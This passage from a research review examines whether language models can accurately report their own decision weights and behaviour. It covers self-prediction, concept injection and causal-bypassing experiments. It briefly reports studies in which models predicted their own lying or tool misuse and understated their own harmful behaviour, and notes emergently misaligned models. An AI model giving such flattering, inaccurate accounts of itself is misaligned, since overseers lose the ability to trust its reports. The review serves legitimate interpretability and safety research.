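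A closer comparison would give models the same task and questions that Morris and colleagues used, have them report in a new context window, and calculate r separately for each kind of decision. It would also need observers to estimate the models' weights, because a model and a person with the same r may differ greatly in how closely an outsider could have matched it.

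## Whether another observer could report the weights as well

In Morris and colleagues' studies, people who only saw someone's choices reported that person's weights less accurately than the chooser did. Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models. If a second model with the same evidence describes the first as accurately as the first describes itself, the first model's accuracy doesn't show self-access, because information both models have is enough to explain it. If the first model is more accurate, it may be using something the second lacks. This result shows less when the second model has little evidence, because it is then easy to beat.

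### Predicting one's own answers

The usual form of the test comes from Binder and colleagues, who asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model reads the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and has to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked for the next country. If it answers "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "o". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning.

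Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

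Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions, to change its behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that only recited what it had learned about itself earlier would have matched the old answers more often.

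The advantage disappeared on some other tasks. Llama learned to predict whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, scored 76.5%, so Llama's score isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. The models also couldn't beat simple guessing when predicting features of their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

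### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally work out that it would write "Fuji" and then report the "u". Another model can't do this as accurately because it would have to simulate a network other than its own. Self-simulation would also explain why the models fail on longer outputs, since a model can hardly work out a whole film review before producing its first word.

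A model can simulate itself without knowing why it answers as it does. It could simulate a choice and correctly predict that it would pick condo A, without knowing whether floor area or ceiling height decided it. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection in their stricter sense, because the model only identifies a property of an ordinary answer.

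Self-simulation is also a poor explanation for accurate weight reports. One simulated choice yields an A or a B, which gives very little information about five weights. To work out that floor area counts twice as much as ceiling height, the model would have to simulate many choices between different condos and compare the results before writing five numbers. The model might instead have access to how much each feature contributed to a single choice, but that would require more than simulating the answer. So Binder and colleagues' positive result doesn't make it much more likely that GPT-4o reports its weights by introspection.

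### Similar models and cheap methods

A model can predict itself better than another model does just because the other is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 open models. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences and also asked the model which was better English. They then checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

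If a model has self-access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no advantage of this kind. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Once they controlled for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. They also found no advantage when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense text where neither word was correct.

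None of these models was trained in self-report, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. But it suggests a gap in that study's design, because GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which one is predicting itself. Lindsey takes the two sets of results together to show that models predict themselves better than others can, because each has access to its own learned concepts, but not that they are aware of their own processing.

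Beating one particular model isn't enough to meet the stricter standard of Song, Lederman and colleagues, which covers every method that costs an outsider no more computation. A single cheap method that works as well is enough to show that a report fails, whereas no experiment can try every method to show that it passes. (They count only computation, so a method doesn't become more expensive because it runs on worse hardware.)

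In their own experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Other models that judged the same sentences were about as accurate as the writer, but none of the models did better than chance. This is good evidence that the models can't report their temperature, but it is little evidence about whether a model that *can* report something about itself does so better than an outsider.

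### Where models explain themselves better

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared how well trained models could explain a target model. The explainers described what a pattern of the target's internal activity represents, predicted what would happen if researchers replaced part of that activity, and predicted how the target's answer to an exam question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". In the last two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the explainers were a trained copy of Qwen3-8B and a trained Llama-3.1-8B. The copy got 64.0% of the replacement predictions exactly right, compared with 54.1% for Llama. On the hint task, the copy scored 83.4% and Llama scored 58.1%.

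For descriptions of internal activity, the advantage depended on how similar the explainer was to the target. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, a copy of it scored 76 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but its score rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal representations. Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representations, which an outsider has to learn.

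That objection applies less to the hints, where the explainers saw only text and the gap was largest. Self-simulation is a plausible explanation for that gap. A copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer the question without the hint, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen knows about the subject. The copy could then be right about the hint's effect without knowing why it worked. However, *Would this change your answer?* found no own-model advantage with the same two models when it tested edits to other prompts. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models on a similar task and found an own-model advantage for one pair, but not consistently across pairs.

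The study closest to the condo experiment is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). A model judged a case described by a short list of attributes, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a case that differed in one or two attributes. If the explanation reveals what mattered, the predictor should guess better with it than without it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors.

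Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

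The models' own explanations helped more in every family. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. About 90% of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, removing another 3% of its errors means about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

Some of this advantage may come from the written reasoning that most of these models produce before they answer, which the other model couldn't see. Gemma 3 doesn't produce any, and its advantage was the smallest, though still clear. The comparison also leaves out closely related models, because Mayne and colleagues took the substitute explanations only from other model families. The other model was also explaining its own answer, which it may have reached by weighing the attributes differently. An explanation from a model that weighed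 them almost the same way might have helped just as much.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any fine-tuning. In the four tasks of its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word of its answer, predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identifies which of several similar questions led to one of its answers, and guesses a secret word from clues it wrote earlier. Models generally did better on these tasks about themselves than other models did about them (p = 0.021).

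This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result because the outsiders had no training on the target's behaviour and nobody controlled for similarity. It also isn't clear how strong the comparison was, because Naphade and colleagues describe it in one place as the average of all the other models and in another as the average of the best-scoring ones, which would be harder to beat. In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. That might be self-knowledge, but being asked to predict a considered choice could also make a model analyse the dilemma more broadly, as Naphade and colleagues themselves suggest.

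### Descriptions that would fit any model

The most extensive negative result comes from Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They measured how often 12 models did things like giving in to pushback, lying under pressure or misusing a tool in various situations, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models had only a description of the situations, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. When they could read the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24.

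A model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* did better, at 0.35. The models seem to have predicted their own behaviour from a rough idea of how AI systems behave. They also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

This wasn't because the models all behaved alike. In tests of whether a model follows a company's rules while helping a customer, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty of model-specific behavior for a self-report to capture. In tests of general ability, the figure was about 4%, so even perfect self-knowledge would hardly have shown up.

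Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might predict a single answer better than a general tendency. The network works out its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training can connect a report to information already present in the network. A rate across many situations depends on how the network handles each one, and the network may not represent that rate anywhere while answering. If it doesn't, training could only add the rate as a stored fact.

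An attribute weight is partly like such a rate. It affects every choice between condos, but the network can act on it without representing the number +80. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, accurate weight reports probably rely on stored facts. But the target weights in the condo experiment were random, so their findings don't show that the reports there were generic. Generic knowledge remains a serious alternative explanation for accurate reports of native weights.

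### Who else could work out Macbeth's weights

The fine-tuned model easily beats an observer who sees only the report prompt. But Singh and colleagues point out in a footnote that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters did.

We can estimate how well such an observer would do. GPT-4o's learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84, so the reliability of the estimates must be at least 0.84², or 0.71. Reliability here is the correlation we would expect between these estimates and new ones based on another fifty choices. The table compares this figure with the models' own reports.

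| Source of the weights | Correlation with GPT-4o's learned weights | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini's learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with only the report prompt | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's own report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Its own report after introspection training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Regression on another fifty choices | at least 0.71 | at least 0.76 |
| Exact knowledge of the target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |

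Before introspection training, an observer could estimate the weights from fifty choices considerably more accurately than the model could report them. After introspection training, the two are about equally accurate, or the observer is still more accurate if the estimates are more reliable than the minimum. An observer who recovered the target weights from Macbeth's training choices could do even better.

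The report doesn't save much computation either. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character, each with five names and numbers, while the observer needs fifty one-letter answers. An observer who can see the probabilities of A and B needs far fewer. If the log-odds followed a weighted sum exactly, six well-chosen pairs would determine the five weights and any general lean towards A or B. Real models don't follow one exactly, but Atkinson and colleagues managed with 16. These reports therefore probably don't meet Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard, at least for models whose probabilities are available.

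Some definitions of privileged access exclude reports of decision weights, however much effort an observer would need to work out the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, describes privileged access as access to information that outsiders can't reliably recover by analysing behaviour alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* similarly requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't recover the information. Decision weights can't meet either condition if the observer can read many of the model's choices. The same problem affects self-reports in general when researchers check them against behaviour, because an observer could have learned the same information from that behaviour. A useful observer test for weights therefore has to limit how many choices the observer sees.

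How much the other observer should be allowed to see depends on what the report is for. A bank that wants to know how its model weighs income against debt can run thousands of invented applications through it, so it should compare the model's report with a regression. The report might still be a useful first guess. Someone whose loan application the model has rejected sees one decision and can't rerun it, so their comparison should be with the weights another capable model would report after reading the same application. If the bank's model does no better, the applicant could learn as much from the other model.

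Regression also needs a list of features to vary. If the model reacts to something nobody thought to include, such as the layout of the form, a regression on income and debt won't find it. A self-report could be valuable here even if it is much less precise, as long as it identifies such influences more often than another model's guesses do.

### A cross-model test for weights

A test of whether a model knows its weights in a way that others can't should compare it with an observer that is as similar to it as possible and has about as much evidence. Random weights make this difficult, because an observer trained to choose as Macbeth would acquire his weights itself.

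One solution is to train two copies of the same model to choose as themselves, without characters, using different random weights for each copy. The first might prefer low ceilings and the second high ones. The experimenters would then collect fifty new choices of each kind from the first copy and train the second on them as facts about another model, in the form "the other model chose condo B". This gives the second copy evidence about the first one's preferences without training it to share them. They would have to check that the second copy's choices still followed its own weights, since the two kinds of training could easily interfere.

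The experimenters would also need to train both copies to report the first copy's weights, using correct reports for half of the kinds of decision. They would then test the copies on the other half, score both against weights estimated from a separate set of choices, and repeat everything with the roles reversed. Since the copies start out identical, similarity or general ability could not easily explain a consistent advantage for the copy that makes the choices. But that advantage would not show whether the copy's reports were based on its decision process or on a stored description of its preferences.

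For native weights, the observer could be a different model, but the score should leave out whatever most models have in common. If nearly all models prefer larger condos, a report should earn credit only for stating how much more or less weight this model gives size than the others do. Blandfort and Pawar used this kind of correction for predicted behaviour, and direct self-reports then added almost nothing.

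Varying the number of choices the observer sees would also help. If the second copy matches the first one's reports after ten choices, asking the model saves little work. If it needs five hundred, a self-report would be useful even if anyone could, in principle, work out the weights without it.

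## Whether the report depends on the decision process

Suppose GPT-4o correctly reports that, when choosing condos as Macbeth, it puts a weight of −40 on ceiling height. The number may come from the process that makes high ceilings count against a condo, or from a separate description of Macbeth that was stored during fine-tuning. In the second case, the model would keep reporting −40 even if its choices changed.

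Right after training, both explanations predict the same report, because the same fifty examples shaped both the choices and the description. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change either the choices or the description without changing the other.

### Causal bypassing

Researchers usually test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. Morris and Plunkett argued in November 2025 that this test can mislead because of causal bypassing, in which the intervention affects the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state. They apply the argument to Plunkett's own experiments as well as to other people's.

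Betley and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether their fine-tuned models introspected when asked about risk, or whether the training data had separately produced both the risky choices and the self-description. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that fine-tuning may have taught their models to report the weights accurately without introspecting.

Fine-tuning is especially open to bypassing because it adjusts many parameters at once, and nothing confines the adjustments to the model's choices. A model trained to predict Macbeth's choices may do better if it represents his dislike of high ceilings. Since it can already answer questions about people, it could use that representation to describe his tastes without making any decision. Even a very simple change can affect both a model's choices and its descriptions of them. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single steering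 vector to a model's activity could reproduce what fine-tuning had taught it, for both insecure code and the word game.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful than before, and their self-descriptions moved back after further training made them behave better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model by asking it questions. But each round of training could have changed the behaviour and the self-description separately, so even matching changes across rounds don't show that the report depends on the decision process.

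Morris and Plunkett care about the difference because they expect grounded reports to stay accurate more often in new situations. For example, a prompt that mentions a steep rise in heating costs might lead the model to weigh ceiling height at −80 instead of −40. A stored description of Macbeth's tastes would still give −40, since no training example covered heating costs. A report that drew on the decision process could reflect the new weight.

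Nobody has yet tested this prediction on attribute weights. A report that depends on the decision process could also be wrong in a new situation if that dependence holds only for familiar kinds of decision.

### Concept injection

Morris and Plunkett's remedy is to find an intervention that could plausibly produce the right report only through the state it changes. The only example they knew of was Lindsey's concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparable ordinary text, which gave a vector that stands for something like "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and added the vector to its activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

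At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. The vector for capital letters has nothing to do with being injected, so Morris and Plunkett saw no way for it to produce the answer "yes" directly. They don't extend this argument to naming the concept. A vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to talk about the ocean whether or not it has detected the injection.

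A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post suggested that even the "yes" could bypass the state. The vector may make the model more likely to mention the ocean, and claiming to have noticed an injected thought is a natural way to do so. Lindsey responded by testing a prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, so that it could mention the ocean either way. The model still detected 18% of injections. With only 50 trials, the true rate could be from about 10% to 31%, but the result counts against the objection. Morris and Plunkett amended their post to say that the experiment might not avoid bypassing after all.

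Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the models may only notice that something is unusual. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still failed to tell the two apart. (Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, because outsiders can't inject anything into them.)

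This suggests that "I detect an injected thought" describes the state more specifically than the model can justify. The reports may still depend on the models' internal states, because a strange prompt also produces a strange internal state, and a detector of strange states would respond to both the prompt and an injected thought.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with much larger open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at its most sensitive layer, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where the effect was clearest, the model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16%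 of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real at the best layers, because the model made these false claims less often than it reported injections.

Other work suggests that the detection involves more than a crude bias. Macar, Yang and colleagues conclude in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that no single linear confound can explain it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies some internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and others that affect which position in the text it points to.

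Even if these reports are fully grounded, they differ from reports of decision weights. A model that can detect that something is odd, but usually can't identify what it is, has far less information than it would need to report that ceiling height has a weight of −40. Concept injection is more useful here as an example of how to choose an intervention than as evidence about weights.

### The demand for second-order computation

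Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation in addition to a causal link. The report has to come from a computation that uses an internal state about another internal state. Using internal states isn't enough, because every layer of a network does that. They compare this with reflective computer programs, which use the values in their memory as ordinary programs do, but can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

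Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity is unusually strong. Such a rule might detect injections very reliably, but it wouldn't represent the activity as something inside the model. Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their three-answer test might work this way. They don't offer a direct test for the second-order condition.

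A useful report of decision weights probably doesn't need to meet that requirement. Singh and colleagues mention the bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes but arguably doesn't represent temperature. The strip still works in a thermostat because its bend depends reliably on the temperature. Similarly, if something in the network made the model report −40 whenever the weight on ceiling height was −40, and −10 whenever it was −10, a bank or a buyer could rely on its reports.

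The rule about strong activity is a poor monitor because activity can be strong without an injection. A weight report could have the same fault. For example, the model might base its report on how much the two ceiling heights in the prompt differ, rather than on how much ceiling height affects its choice. Singh and colleagues recommend checking whether a supposed monitor still works when the usual cue is absent, and whether it generalises to all the cases it should cover. Both checks matter to anyone who wants to use the reports, whatever they think about second-order states.

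Second-order computation might matter more for the range of questions a model can answer about its decisions. A direct link from one state to one number lets a model answer only one question. A model that represented its own decision as a decision might also be able to report that the decision was close, or that it had ignored the traffic noise, without separate training for each answer. That seems plausible, but the experiments on weights haven't tested it.

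### Explanations that follow a changing model

Guo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that trained self-reports can depend on current behaviour. They trained models to say how their answers would change if part of the prompt were removed. In one task, that part was a hint in an exam question, such as "Hint: A". In another, it was an instruction about how to judge someone's conduct in a Reddit post. In a third, it was a claim about who the user was, which could affect whether the model refused a request.

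The training explanations came from the original model, Qwen3-8B, and stayed fixed during training. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B, and the model learns to give it. But training also changes the model's behaviour, and it may end up answering B in both cases, which would make the explanation wrong for the trained model.

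To limit such changes, Guo and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the model's ordinary answers move away from the original model's. Some drift remained, and they examined the test cases where the correct explanation differed between the original and trained models. In these cases, the trained model's explanation matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for the refusals. They call this match introspective coupling.

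Without the penalty, the effect disappeared, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's behaviour also drifted much further from the original's. On the hint task, it behaved like the original model on about 54% of training questions without the penalty, and on about 86% with it.

Guo and colleagues think that coupling develops when the training explanations stay mostly true of the model as it changes. They tested this by rewriting the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or less, the model's explanations no longer fit either version of itself. Explanations from a different model also produced coupling. Llama-3.1-8B's correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's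 still explained its own behaviour better than it explained either original model's. However, its accuracy about itself was 69% instead of 88%.

Their account doesn't explain all the results. Higher learning rates made the behaviour drift further from the original, which should have weakened the coupling, but the advantage for current behaviour grew. Only fairly large adapters produced the effect. Much smaller adapters could still lead to accurate reports in the Qwen3 weight experiments, so the conditions that apply to Guo and colleagues' task don't carry over directly to reporting weights.

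To test whether the drifted behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the drifted model achieved when explaining itself.

Bypassing is harder to rule out because the same training changed both the behaviour and the explanations. But none of the training explanations described the drift, so bypassing could account for the result only if the training had also shifted the explanations in the right direction for each question through a separate mechanism.

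An experiment with nonsense questions makes this still less likely. Guo and colleagues trained the model to explain its answers to real exam questions. At the same time, they trained it to answer invented questions, such as which label a "sorvian crystal" gets in the "Lomar schema", but gave it no explanations for those. The model could explain its behaviour on 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on, and on 79.8% of new ones, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations. A model without the nonsense training could explain this model's behaviour only at chance level.

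The 79.8% is more informative because the new questions have no right answers and the model had never answered them before, so it can't have stored a description of what it would say. It most likely works out its answer without the hint and reports that, which is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. Self-simulation makes the report depend on the process that answers questions, but it gives the model only the outcome of that process, not the weights behind it.

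Guo and colleagues also looked for the connection inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They then copied internal activity from one question to the other, one layer and one position in the text at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation. Places that had a large effect on the answer also tended to have a large effect on the explanation:

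| Model | Correlation between effects on the answer and on the explanation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 |
| Trained on explanations without the penalty | 0.527 |
| Trained on explanations with the penalty | 0.89 |

Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation contains the question, so the model reads the same text in both tasks. The fairest comparison is therefore with the model trained without the penalty, whose correlation of 0.527 is far below 0.89. For the answer the model would give *without* the hint, which its explanation has to state, the effects were smaller and correlated only when activity was copied in one of the two directions. Guo and colleagues can't explain the asymmetry.

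Plunkett and colleagues' introspection training did not penalize changes in the model's choices. If Guo and colleagues' findings carry over to this training, adding such a penalty could make the model's reports follow its learned weights more closely than they follow the training targets.

### Comparing the decision and the report inside the network

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson and colleagues studied the attribute weights themselves. Their Qwen3-32B model made good choices early in training but reported its weights accurately only much later, which let them compare two versions of the same network.

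Atkinson and colleagues first removed the trained changes layer by layer to find where the model kept the characters' preferences. In the later, accurate version, the choices and the reports both responded to removals five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate version. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for its existing language machinery to use. This would also explain why their 14-billion-parameter model reported its weights better when they trained only its early layers.

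Next, they asked whether the two tasks rely on the same trained changes. They used the 32 pairs of models that had each learned one new character on top of either the inaccurate or the accurate version. In each model, a small adapter held what the model had learned about the new character. They turned this adapter up gradually from off to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's choices and, separately, to the change in the numbers it reported. They then compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, where 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions.

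The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Contributions to the choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models' preferences seem to have ended up too late in the network for the reports to draw on them.

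Since the contributions are only estimates, Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is causal evidence that what drives the accurate models' choices also affects their reports.

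The similarity score works better for groups than for single models. The accurate models' scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.26 around an average of 0.34), so some scored no higher than typical inaccurate models. Among the hundred characters that Atkinson and colleagues compared within one model, those with higher similarity had only slightly more accurate reports, with a correlation of 0.20 and an interval that reached almost to zero. The main result didn't depend on how they selected their pairs, though, since ten randomly chosen pairs still gave a difference of 0.21.

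A bigger limitation is that the study compares accurate reports with inaccurate ones, while causal bypassing concerns accurate reports alone. Some accurate reports may depend on the decision process, while others come from a separate description. Atkinson and colleagues recognise this possibility and call a model that reports accurately from a separate description a "correct confabulator". Some of their accurate models with low similarity could be examples, but the study can't identify them.

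Researchers could test the similarity score on models that report accurately because they were taught the answer separately. To build one, they could train one adapter on Macbeth's choices and another on statements of his weights, then use both at once. If the score stayed low for these models and high for models trained only on choices, it would be much better evidence of grounding.

Another possibility fits neither of the explanations at the start of this section. Fine-tuning may store the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the model may use this fact both to choose condos and to describe his tastes. The report would then be a recollection, but it wouldn't bypass the decision process, because the stored fact helps determine the decision. Atkinson and colleagues' results fit this possibility well, because a preference stored early in the network would be available for both tasks,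 and the same parts of the adapter would matter for both.

Reports of this kind would stay accurate if further training changed the stored fact. They could still be wrong if something later in the network changed the choice, such as a bias toward option A or an overreaction to large numbers.

### Changing the weights without changing the description

The closest existing test is in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which steered models with vectors from several sources and measured both their risky choices and their questionnaire answers. Vectors derived from a model's own choices changed its behaviour but barely changed its self-reports, which moved no further than they did under control vectors. Vectors derived from personality descriptions moved the self-reports further than the controls did in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't reliably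 change how much risk the model took.

Choosing and self-description look like two separate systems here. In the work of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a single vector trained on risky choices changed both the choices and the self-descriptions. The difference may come from how the researchers obtained their vectors. It may also arise because a questionnaire covers risk in general, while the choices involve a particular task. A person can be careful with money and still enjoy climbing, so even someone with good self-knowledge may describe a general attitude to risk that doesn't match their choices in one task. Attribute weights would allow a closer comparison, because the report concerns the same kind of choice that the researchers measure.

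It is hard to change how much ceiling height affects the model's choices without altering any stored description of Macbeth. One way would be to interfere only with how the network processes the figures. The model needs the words "Macbeth", "condo" and "ceiling height" to recall that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, but it needs the actual heights, 9 and 12 feet, only to choose between the condos.

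In the Qwen3-32B model that reports its weights well, researchers could search for a small internal change, at the positions of the two ceiling heights, that makes ceiling height count for less. They would find this change using only the model's choices, not its reports. They would then estimate the weights again from new choices to confirm that the weight on ceiling height had moved from −40 to, say, −10 while the other four weights stayed about the same. With the change still in place, they would ask the model for its weights.

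A second intervention would work in the other direction. The researchers would leave the figures alone and train the model on plain statements that Macbeth loves high ceilings, without any choices. Together, the two interventions should distinguish the possible explanations:

| Where the report comes from | After changing how the network handles the figures | After training on statements about Macbeth |
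|---|---|---|
| The decision process as it runs | Choices and report both change | Neither changes |
| A separate stored description | Only the choices change | Only the report changes |
| A stored preference that also guides the choices | Only the choices change | Choices and report both change |

Real results would probably be less clear-cut, so it would be better to repeat the first intervention for all five features and many characters, increasing some weights, reducing some and reversing the sign of others. The score would be the correlation between the changes in the learned weights and the changes in the reported weights. An intervention that only disrupted the model might shrink all the reported weights, but those changes wouldn't match the changes in the learned weights.

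The experiment would also need the kind of control that Singh and colleagues used for injections, because weakening the signal from the ceiling heights might have the same effect as showing the model two condos with nearly equal ceilings. If the reported weight fell just as much when the researchers edited the text to make the ceilings nearly equal, the model would be reporting how much the ceilings differed rather than how much weight it gave to ceiling height. Random internal changes of the same size would provide another baseline.

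If the report stayed at −40, the intervention may have come too late in the network. The report might draw on an early stage of the decision, before the model combines Macbeth's preferences with the figures. Repeating the intervention at different layers would show how much of the decision process the report depends on.

An easier and sensible first step would be to check whether the model forms any preference between the two condos in the report prompt. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the model's choice from its internal activity on ordinary decision prompts, then apply it to the report prompts. If the classifier detected no choice, the report would very likely not depend on a decision in progress, and a stored preference would become the more likely source.

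## Reporting influences that are not simple weights

To report Macbeth's weights, a model only has to give a number for each of five features named in the prompt. Much of what people want to know about a model, such as which rule it follows in a game or which phrase in a long prompt led it into a mistake, doesn't fit that format. Several research groups tested broader kinds of self-report in 2026, and most of the results were worse.

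### Stating a learned rule

In early 2026, Emil Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Ryd and colleagues then asked them to explain their answers and state the rules they were following.

The easiest task was sorting four to eight numbers into increasing order. In the second, the prompt contained two tables, one giving a number for each Greek letter and the other a colour for each number. Given two letters, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour of the result. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, the answer was the colour listed for 5. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, and the tables changed with every example, so the model could not rely on memorised answers. The third task was an invented game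 on a 4×4 board, in which a piece can capture only when it moves off certain "hot" squares, and the fourth was chess puzzles.

Both models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of the board game and chess didn't improve along with their play. They tended to make up rules, for example that the square *between* the two pieces has to be hot.

They could usually explain the sorting, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the sorted list was already in their context and increasing order is the obvious guess. Ryd and colleagues had the same problem with a version of the table task that used addition. The trained model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. The rule has to be hard to guess for this test to work, just as Macbeth's weights have to be random.

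The failures are also hard to interpret. Nobody knows how a network picks a chess move, so a grader can judge only whether the explanation makes sense as chess. The board game's rules are known, but the solved set has only 480 positions. A model might learn good moves for many of them without learning the capture rule, in which case it would have no rule to state.

Letting the models reason in writing didn't help. Ryd and colleagues rewarded them for good moves in the board game and let them reason before moving. Both learned to play, but neither could state the rules afterwards, and gpt-oss-20b continued to report that it didn't know the game.

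One reader fairly objected that these two models were small. An 8-billion-parameter Llama might well have failed to report random weights too, as the smaller Qwen3 models did. The reader also said that neither model had reasoning training, but gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model.

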